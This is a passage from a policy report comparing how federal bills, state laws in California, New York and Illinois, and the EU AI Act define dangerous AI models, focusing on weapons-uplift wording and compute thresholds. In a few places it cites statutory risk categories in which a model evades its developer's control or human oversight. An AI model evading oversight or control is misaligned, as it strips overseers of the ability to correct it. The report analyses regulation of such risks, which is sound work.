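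The NSA has people who understand hacking to make the decision, but it also has a stake in the outcome. It breaks into foreign computer networks to gather intelligence, and early access to the best hacking models would help it do so. In August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same director sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision. That would allow an independent check without publishing the benchmark, though developers would still not know the threshold in advance.

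## Bills in Congress that copied the wording

If Congress had enacted the definition in section 3(k), it would have survived when Trump revoked the order. Several members put parts of it into bills. The closest copy, in a 2024 export control bill, kept most of the weapons clause. Two versions of a transparency bill used the description of the model and the general language about risk but left out the weapons example. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

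### An export-control version of the definition

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *ENFORCE Act* (2024) on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats. The bill, H.R. 8315, would have amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of commercial technology with military uses. It would have created a category called the "covered artificial intelligence system", with an interim definition taken largely from section 3(k) of the order.

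McCaul's bill kept "high levels of performance", "serious risk", "substantially lowering the barrier of entry", and the verbs "design, synthesize, acquire, or use". It also kept the examples about hacking and human control, and covered systems even if they came with safeguards. Most of its changes broadened the definition.

The order's weapons clause refers only to "non-experts", but the ENFORCE Act's version has "experts or non-experts". A model that helped only experienced weapons scientists would have met the Act's version. The broader wording suits export control, because the buyer may be a foreign government with trained staff. It also makes the clause easier to meet, since an official could rely on evidence about whichever group gained more. In OpenAI's inconclusive trial of GPT-4, for example, accuracy rose more for the biologists than for the students.

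The bill also added "or weapons of mass destruction" after CBRN weapons, without defining the phrase. In everyday use the two terms mean roughly the same thing, so the addition may have no effect. But the federal criminal law on weapons of mass destruction also covers ordinary bombs and grenades. An official who used that definition could have applied the clause to a model that helped people build conventional explosives.

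Biden's order covers a model that someone could "easily" modify to make it dangerous. McCaul's bill replaced that word with "foreseeably", which concerns how predictable the change is, not how difficult. For example, a foreign weapons laboratory might make a model dangerous by spending a year and $20 million training it on secret data. That would not be easy, but an official who knew about the laboratory could foresee it. The bill's wording therefore covers modifications by determined, well-funded buyers, whereas the order's mainly covers simple ones, such as removing a model's refusals. The bill might not cover an easy modification that nobody could have predicted, though few dangerous modifications are likely to fit that description.

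The bill dropped all of section 3(k)'s conditions on training, size and range of uses. Its underlying term, "artificial intelligence system", means "any software or hardware implementation" of AI, including model weights. An eight-billion-parameter model that was good at weapons tasks would have qualified, although it is too small for the order's definition. A specialized biological model such as ESM3, which probably fails the order's condition on broad data, could also have qualified. Dropping these conditions closed the clearest gap in section 3(k) but left the capability test as the only real limit on the category.

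The bill made that test easier to meet by including any system that "can reasonably be expected to exhibit" the listed capabilities. An official could have shown this by pointing to the system's "technical similarity or equivalent performance" to models in which such capabilities had "emerged unexpectedly". If tests had shown that one model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, an official could have treated a similar model as covered without testing it on weapons tasks, which would have helped with the shortage of direct evidence. A reasonable expectation requires less than a positive finding but more than an inability to rule the danger out, which was Anthropic's reason for protecting Claude Opus 4. The comparison could still mislead, because two models with the same general scores may differ on weapons tasks if one developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

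The bill also made two smaller edits to the definition. It deleted "powerful" from the hacking example, so weaker cyberattacks could count, and it narrowed the interests at risk to "national security and foreign policy", leaving out the economy and public health. The narrower list probably excludes few models, since a model that helps people make weapons or attack networks would usually threaten national security too.

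### The powers attached to the definition

The order required companies that met its reporting test to send information to the government. The ENFORCE Act would have let the government stop companies from transferring covered systems abroad. The president could have required a Commerce Department license to export a system, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee stressed in its summary that the bill would allow, but not require, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to use this power.

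The bill also allowed licensing of "other activities" that may support the design, development, production or use of a covered system. The committee gave the example of requiring leading American AI companies to run security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. The text is much broader. It applies to Americans "wherever located" and does not expressly require a foreign partner, so read literally, it could cover an engineer in California helping to build a covered model for an American company. A court might well have read it more narrowly, because the licensing power had to serve the purposes of export control.

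The ENFORCE Act could also have affected open-weight models. Export rules generally do not cover information that is already public, but the bill would have let officials require licenses even for items "not subject to control" under the existing statute. They might have used this power to require a license before a company published a covered model's weights, since anyone abroad could then download them.

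The bill's last section would have amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers in a declared emergency but protects trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. The protection does not cover material under certain export controls, which the statute identifies by citing a repealed law. The committee presented the amendment as an update to that citation, but it would also have widened the exception. The old citation covers only some kinds of export control, while the new one covers the whole section to which the bill added AI licensing. If model weights count as informational materials, the weights of a covered system could have lost the protection.

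The definition's vague words would have mattered more here than in the order. Willful violations of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 for withholding information under the Defense Production Act. A company would have needed to know whether its model "substantially" lowered a barrier before sending it to a customer abroad. BIS could have reduced this problem by publishing a list of controlled models or technical specifications. The definition alone would not have created a license requirement, because the president would have had to impose one.

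McCaul's bill, the ENFORCE Act, used the copied wording as an interim definition. It required the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations with a final definition within 365 days, after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary had to consider "technical and non-technical factors" but did not have to keep any of the interim language. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the interim definition would have stayed in force. Biden's order instead used a number as its interim test. The bill's approach would have let officials act immediately against a dangerous small model, but would have given companies less certainty.

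The case for the bill was that BIS could block exports of the most advanced chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over the AI systems that companies trained on them. The committee also claimed that without the bill, American researchers could work in Chinese laboratories on AI capable of producing advanced biological weapons "with no way for BIS to respond". This is hard to accept, because the 2018 act already allowed controls on Americans' activities relating to chemical and biological weapons. The narrower point about unclear authority was reasonable in 2024, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models without any such amendment, though the legal basis was unclear.

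### The attempt to attach it to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The annual defense authorization bill offered a quicker route to a floor vote. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so members often try to attach other measures to it.

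On 7 June 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *Proposed NDAA Amendments Could Increase Export Controls, Sanctions on China* described a bipartisan amendment clarifying that BIS could restrict exports of AI software to foreign adversaries, especially China. The description matches the ENFORCE Act. Members had proposed more than 1,300 amendments, according to the news site MeriTalk, and the House Rules Committee cut them to 350.

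The ENFORCE text does not appear to have been among those 350. The House Rules Committee's *House Report 118-551* (2024) lists the amendments that could receive a vote, and the entry under McCaul's name concerns sterilizing medical instruments in military hospitals. The committee allowed other AI proposals, including one to speed up the Defense Department's use of large language models. Democrats on the committee made ten motions to add amendments it had left out, but none concerned AI exports.

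The committee left the AI export amendment out and gave no reason in its report. The 43–3 vote suggests the idea had broad support among members who worked on foreign affairs, but not enough to get it onto the defense bill. The ENFORCE Act lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 17 days before Trump revoked the order its definition came from.

### Two versions of a transparency bill

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had used section 3(k) even earlier, for a quite different purpose. On 22 December 2023, less than eight weeks after Biden signed the order, he and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), H.R. 6881. The bill directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to write rules on what companies must disclose about their models and training data. Its findings covered copyright lawsuits,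 biased facial recognition and inaccurate answers about health and loans.

The bill called its category "foundation model". It kept the order's conditions on broad data, self-supervision and range of uses, along with the capability test and the safeguards sentence, but dropped all three examples of dangerous tasks. It lowered the size condition from "tens of billions" of parameters to one billion and added the word "generally". GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, meets this size condition. The word "generally" suggests that a model below one billion could also count, as Mowshowitz had wanted for the order.

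The copied risk language fits the 2023 bill poorly. The bill counted a model as a foundation model only if it was good at tasks that "could pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model that copied artists' work or gave biased loan advice might not meet that condition, even though it was the sort of model that worried the sponsors. A company could therefore have avoided disclosing its training data by arguing that its model was not dangerous. The condition makes more sense in Biden's order, which aimed to find threats to national security.

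Beyer fixed this in the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, H.R. 8094, which he introduced on 26 March with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. In this version, "foundation model" describes only the software. The one-billion-parameter floor remains, but a model can now also qualify through its adaptability or the range of its outputs if its developer designed it for "generality of output". The capability test has moved to the definition of "covered entity", which determines which companies have duties.

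A company is a covered entity if it provides a foundation model that meets any one of these conditions:

- It performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that "could pose a significant risk" to security, the economy, public health or safety, consumer protection or civil rights.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
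- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the company.

The other three conditions make the risk test unnecessary for the largest companies. A chatbot provider with 50 million users has to comply even if its model is harmless, without anyone first deciding what counts as a dangerous ability. The 2023 threshold was 30,000 users a month or 100,000 outputs, so the new version covers far fewer companies based on popularity alone. The computing-power condition includes fine-tuning, which the order didn't clearly include or exclude.

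The risk test still matters for smaller companies. Suppose a startup offers a general model with three billion parameters to 5,000 customers, and the model is very good at ranking job applicants. It probably falls outside the order's definition, because it has too few parameters and poses no obvious threat to national security. Under the 2026 bill, the startup could be a covered entity because biased rankings might threaten civil rights. The change from "serious" to "significant" may also lower the standard a little, since "significant" can mean merely "not trivial". But the bill doesn't define "significant" or provide a way to measure the risk, so the effect of the change would depend on how the FTC or a court interpreted the word.

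In the 2026 bill, the capability test has moved, but the safeguards sentence is still attached to the definition of "foundation model". That definition no longer depends on what a model can do, so the sentence has almost no effect there. The risk test for companies has no such sentence, so a startup could argue that a model that refuses dangerous requests does not "exhibit" dangerous performance, an argument the order ruled out. The FTC could reply that the refusals are easy to remove. The misplaced sentence looks like a drafting mistake, as does a reference in the passage on updating the thresholds. That passage mentions "monthly output instances" under the first condition, but the first condition is now the risk test and contains no such number.

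The 2023 bill directed the FTC to consider separate rules for open models, while the 2026 version exempts any "fully open-source model". It does not define that phrase, so a company that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training data secret could not be sure whether it was exempt. Under the order, by contrast, publishing the weights made it easier for a model to meet the definition.

Both versions of the bill mention weapons only as a subject for disclosure. The 2023 version would have the FTC consider requiring companies to disclose a model's test results and how it handles risky questions, and the 2026 version would make the FTC require this. The 2023 list of risky questions includes "biological or chemical synthesis", and the 2026 list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies could redact details that would endanger public safety if they explained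 why. The FTC could let them comply by including the information in a system card, which many leading developers already publish. It would enforce the rules as it does those on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it could not block the release of a model for being dangerous. The 2023 bill lapsed at the end of its Congress, and the 2026 bill is not known to have left the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

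### Remote access to chips and models

Lawler is also the lead sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, which has advanced further than any of the bills that copied the definition. Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying certain advanced chips, but the companies may still be able to use them by renting time in a data center elsewhere. Lawler's bill would extend the 2018 act to cover such remote access.

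The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It does not contain the order's weapons clause. The only wording it shares with the order is "serious risk", a phrase too common to show copying.

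An earlier version of the bill may have been closer to the order's wording. During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the bill was meant to address activities such as training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, automate cyberattacks or "evade human oversight". The order lists the same three dangers in the same sequence. He also described the bill as covering "foreign persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although the text before the House covers any foreign person. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) described the Senate companion bill, S. 3519, in the same terms as Baumgartner. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) notes that the House considered a modified version. A 2024 predecessor, H.R. 8152, had named AI, quantum computing and hacking tools as specific concerns, according to the civic website ModernAction.

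Baumgartner was most likely working from a description of an older draft. Removing the examples would have simplified the Secretary's task, because the government would only have to show that a foreign company's use of the chips could pose a serious risk, not that its planned model could help anyone build a weapon. But it would also give companies less idea of which uses the government will restrict.

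Supporters of the bill somewhat overstate the gap in current law. The advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argues that BIS has no authority to require a license when foreigners use controlled chips remotely to train models. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* agrees that BIS has not broadly regulated such access, but describes 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that providing chips for AI training could require a license in some cases involving military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The bill would replace this partial, indirect power with an explicit, general one.

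The bill could also affect AI models themselves. Baker McKenzie cites software used over the internet as an example of what BIS could regulate. Under Lawler's bill, a foreigner's use of a controlled model over the internet would count as remote access if the Secretary found a serious risk. Commerce would then not have to argue that answering a foreigner's questions is an export, a claim that was debatable when it acted against Anthropic.

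The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, also titled *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, lead the Senate version.

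### Bills that used a different test

Some members wanted stronger federal powers over the same weapons risks but did not copy the wording of section 3(k). Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, S. 5616, on 19 December 2024. The bill's category, the "covered frontier artificial intelligence model", has almost the same name as the one in Trump's 2026 order but depends on computing power. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 operations, people in the United States can use it, and it is either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear or radioactive materials, or hacking.

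The specialized part of this definition would have had little effect. Even ESM3, a very large protein model by current standards, used only about a hundredth of the required computing power in training. The order's separate biological threshold suited such models much better.

Romney's bill specified what to compare a model with, which the order's weapons clause leaves open. A new office in the Commerce Department would have set a "baseline risk", defined as a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model. Developers would have tested whether their models raised the risk above that level. This clearly describes an uplift test, although it does not specify whether the "person" is a beginner or an expert. The baseline could include help from models below the computing-power threshold, so the same covered model would appear to add less risk as those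 models improved.

The office would have had up to 90 days to review a model before release, and could have prohibited its release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the dangers. Biden's order gave officials no such power. As in section 3(k), safeguards did not affect whether Romney's bill covered a model, but they could determine whether the company could release it. This seems a better arrangement, because officials would review every very large model and could still allow the release of those with effective safeguards. The bill had little chance of passing, however, because Romney introduced it only about two weeks before that Congress ended.

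A 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is much broader. *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (TRUMP AMERICA AI Act) covers subjects from children's online safety to copyright and electricity prices. Its general definitions do not use the term "dual-use foundation model" or the weapons clause. They define a "covered entity" partly by thresholds that the FTC would set, such as annual revenue above $500 million. A separate part would create an evaluation program for advanced AI, with mandatory participation and penalties.

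Another 2026 bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would require an examination of safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. Such a bill doesn't need a precise definition of a dangerous model, because it calls for research and standards rather than regulating a category of companies.

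### The wordings side by side

The table compares the main federal texts. The row for the Remote Access Security Act describes the version the House debated in January 2026.

| Text | Size or computing power | Modification | Risk | Weapons wording | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3(k), 2023 | "At least tens of billions of parameters" | "Could be easily modified" | "Serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety | "Non-experts"; CBRN weapons | Revoked, January 2025 |
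| Transparency Act, 2023 | "Generally" at least 1 billion parameters | "Could be easily modified" | "Serious risk" to the same interests | None in the definition | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| ENFORCE Act, 2024 | None | "Could foreseeably be modified" | "Serious risk" to national security and foreign policy | "Experts or non-experts"; CBRN weapons "or weapons of mass destruction" | Approved in committee; lapsed, January 2025 |
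| S. 5616, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | None | CBRN and cyber risks above a "baseline" | None of the order's wording | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act, 2026 | None | None | "Serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | None | Passed the House; in the Senate |
| Transparency Act, 2026 | "Generally" at least 1 billion parameters; 10^26 operations is one trigger for duties | "Could be easily modified" | "Significant risk"; adds consumer protection and civil rights | None in the definition | In a House committee |

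Of these bills, only the ENFORCE Act copied the weapons clause, and its sponsors planned to replace the definition within a year. The general wording about serious risk and easy modification spread more easily. It suits almost any policy goal but does little to identify a particular danger.

No known federal statute copies the definition. Legis1 reported in 2026 that Congress had enacted no law giving the government broad powers to regulate AI development and use. No known state law uses the term "dual-use foundation model" either, and California's SB 53 uses "frontier model" instead. The 2026 Transparency Act and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

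## Later laws that define dangerous models in other words

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at roughly the same models as Biden's order, but none uses his definition. All three laws cover models based on computing power, regardless of how dangerous they are, and set each developer's duties based on its revenue. Help with weapons appears in a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which the largest covered companies have to assess. Most of this approach comes from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

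### The two versions of SB 1047

SB 1047 dates from February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed the order. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 used the term "covered model" for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the order. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the term also included models trained with enough computing power that people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained above that threshold "in 2024".

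The alternative test was meant to keep the definition current. Suppose that by 2026 better methods let a developer match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations while using only 2 × 10^25. The new model would fall below the order's threshold, but the May version of SB 1047 would cover it. The test compared general performance, which developers measure routinely, so nobody would have had to test the model for weapons capabilities.

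After objections that the bill would hold back innovation, the State Assembly replaced this test with a minimum training cost. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the final text, which covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

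The Institute for Law & AI points out that these changes have opposite effects. The performance test would have added models to the category as training became more efficient, while the cost floor would have removed them as computing became cheaper. If prices fell by 90%, a training run that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost $15 million, and an equally capable model would no longer count. The floor protected small developers, but it was poorly suited to a bill about mass casualties. From 2027 a state agency could have adjusted the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost floor, apart from an inflation adjustment.

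The bill's treatment of weapons also changed. Under an early version, summarized by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". This is an uplift test, which compares the same task with and without the model. It resembles the order's weapons clause more closely than anything in the later state laws does, but it applies to experts as well as beginners.

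The final text instead defined "critical harm", which covered the same weapons and mass casualties if a model "caused or materially enabled" them. It excluded harm from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. The two versions could lead to different results for a model that gathers scattered facts from forty published papers and corrects a beginner's mistakes in making a weapon. The model would meet the early test because the weapon would be much harder to make without it, but under the final text the developer could argue that every fact was already public.

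Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors every year.

SB 1047 borrowed from the order's reporting section, not its definition. The bill repeated the 10^26 threshold and the order's figures for a large computing cluster, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the cost floor and the computing threshold, but the law he signed a year later has the same weakness.

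### How SB 53 decides who is covered

After the veto, Newsom convened a panel of experts, whose report heavily influenced SB 53, according to Miranda Bogen's entry in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues. The law, enacted on 29 September 2025, has three nested categories, as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

1. A **foundation model** is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
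2. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later.
3. A **large frontier developer** has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Bogen traces the description of a foundation model to the Stanford paper that also supplied much of section 3(k). California left out self-supervision and any minimum number of parameters, so neither the training method nor the size of the finished model matters by itself. The law also counts computing power used in later training, which settles a question about fine-tuning that the order left open. Bogen notes that the law still may not count computing power used to answer questions, and that it misses small models distilled from covered ones.

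Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments for each new model. A company with a very large model but only $100 million in revenue therefore doesn't have to disclose whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

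The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings. It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law. Bogen quotes the sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, as wanting to regulate only "a small number of well-resourced companies" and their most advanced models.

California's Department of Technology must review the three main coverage definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A computing threshold does much better on all three criteria than a test like the order's weapons clause. The department can only recommend that the legislature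 change the definitions, and the required review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### "Expert-level assistance"

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 lists weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in the same order.

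The weapons wording describes the quality of the help, whereas the order's clause describes how much easier the task becomes for non-experts. A model that is only as good as a competent laboratory technician might substantially lower the barrier for a beginner, and so match the order's clause, without giving expert-level assistance. A model that helps an experienced weapons scientist solve a problem that only a few specialists understand does give expert-level assistance, but that help doesn't lower the barrier for non-experts.

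California's wording is easier to test because specialists can judge whether a model's advice is as good as their own, as they did when they rated Claude Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4. Nobody has to recruit novices or decide how large an improvement is "substantial". The rest of the definition is much harder to apply because a developer must judge whether the help creates a material risk of more than 50 casualties, which depends on who might use the model and whether they could get the materials.

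SB 53 also names different actions from the order. "Creation" covers building a nuclear bomb, which the order's list did not clearly include. "Release" suits a pathogen or a gas better than a bomb. SB 53 omits "acquire", so helping someone buy or steal a finished weapon may not count unless it also counts as helping to release one.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". This addresses the baseline problem in the order's weapons clause. A developer can use a textbook or website, but not a rival chatbot, to show that its model adds nothing new. SB 1047 was more lenient because an AI model too small for the law to cover could count as a public source. The phrase "substantially similar form" also makes it harder for a developer to argue that a detailed, personalized plan was already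 public because its parts were scattered across many papers.

As in Romney's 2024 bill, safeguards do not affect whether SB 53 covers a model, but they can reduce the catastrophic risk that a developer has to report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally aimed at companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes including the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Maldonado notes that the bill also covered distilled models.

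Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law into line with California's SB 53. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and weapons clause as the California law.

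New York's amended law is clearer than the original bill but covers somewhat less. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to train a small imitation with 10^24 operations. The original bill had a rule on distillation for such cases. Under the amended law, the large model is a frontier model, but the small one most likely is not, even if it acquired the larger model's skill at weapons tasks.

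Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill's text, published by the Illinois General Assembly, repeats "expert-level assistance" and the exclusion for public information. The law's main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, which no other state had required, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

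| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Weapons wording | "Expert-level assistance" | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |
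| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Start of duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |

The main advantage of this pattern is that whether the law applies no longer depends on vague words about weapons. A large developer that is unsure what "expert-level" means must still publish a framework and explain how it assesses the danger.

The weapons wording has less effect in these laws. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and none of the three laws bans the release of a model that crosses them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, complains that companies can technically comply with California's law without publishing anything meaningful, and gives xAI's "barebones" framework as an example. A worrying test result alone does not count as a critical safety incident, which for weapons mostly requires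 harm that has already happened.

The laws bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the definition can still matter in court. But the laws protect reasonable statements made in good faith, and reasonable people can disagree about whether help is expert-level.

### The federal drafts of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Bullock found some of its transparency provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 53 and a largely similar definition of catastrophic risk.

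The draft differed in two ways that affect coverage. Only a company with more than $50 million in revenue counted as a frontier developer, so a startup with less would have had none of these duties, however large its model. The draft also dropped the condition that the casualties come from a single incident. Ten poisonings with six victims each would together exceed the limit of 50 under the draft, but not under the state laws.

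The draft would also have imposed a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the California, New York and Illinois laws were the most likely to be affected. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written, saying the ban was too broad.

A 22 July text of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) seems to develop the same proposal. It restores the single-incident condition but changes the weapons clause, which now covers a model that provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a CBRN or cyber weapon.

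This means a model can qualify without giving expert-level help. A model that finds the error in a beginner's failed experiment might qualify, since nobody has published advice on that particular failure. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the order's weapons clause in this respect, though it never mentions non-experts and still requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The new wording is flawed, however, because a developer could argue that assistance is publicly available if a rival chatbot, or even its own, offers the same help to everyone. Yet the bill keeps California's exclusion for public information, which does not count anything available only from foundation models, so the clause and the exclusion use different baselines. The drafters probably meant help that people cannot get without AI, and they could easily say so.

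The act also changes the tests for size. A large frontier developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company that has spent $2 billion but sold only $60 million worth of products in that time would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not in California. Spending is probably the better measure for young AI companies, which can build very capable models long before they earn much.

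Officials could raise the act's computing and financial thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better training methods produced dangerous models below 10^26 operations, they would have to wait for Congress to lower the computing threshold.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, applied similar ideas to antitrust law in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, dated 18 June 2026. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law. Latta's amendment would let AI companies share information about certain risks, or agree to delay a dangerous model, if they gave the government written notice of any delay. One of those risks is the potential for AI to "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon.

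Latta's wording keeps the order's idea of a substantial effect but drops the references to a barrier and to non-experts, so help to anyone can count. The vagueness of "substantially" made companies' duties uncertain under the order. In the amendment, it would instead make their protection uncertain, because a company sued for joining a delay would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. The word "potential" would help, because the company would not have to prove that the model had actually made a weapon easier to build.

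None of these three proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. In July, Bullock still described the Great American AI Act as an unintroduced draft, and it is unclear whether the House voted on Latta's amendment. All three face the same January 2027 deadline as the other pending bills.

### The European Union's version of the barrier

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Maldonado notes that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold, whereas California's reviewers can only recommend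 a change.

The EU AI Act's weapons language is in Recital 110, part of its explanatory introduction. The recital mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways barriers to entry can fall for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. This sounds like Biden's order, and the dates would allow copying, since EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, more than a month after he signed the order.

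The recital's wording suggests a source other than the order. It lists the same four activities, in the same sequence, as the July 2023 White House commitments and the G7 code that repeated them, whereas the order's definition has "design, synthesize, acquire, or use". The recital also lacks "substantially" and "non-experts", the two most distinctive parts of the order's weapons clause, and its list of risks includes self-replication, which the order mentions only in its reporting section. It attributes the list to "international approaches", a phrase that fits a G7 code better than an American executive order. Nuclear risks appear in the recital and the G7 code but not in the July commitments, so the G7 code is the most likely direct source. On this evidence, the recital and the order's definition are related through the July commitments, and neither was copied from the other.

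The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is slightly closer to the order. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its entry on CBRN risks includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do. The word "significantly" sets a minimum, as "substantially" does in the order. The wording may come from the order, but by 2025 AI companies used similar words in their own policies. "Malicious actors" can be experts, so the Code also covers a model that helps a trained virologist make a pathogen more dangerous.

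| Text | Weapons wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
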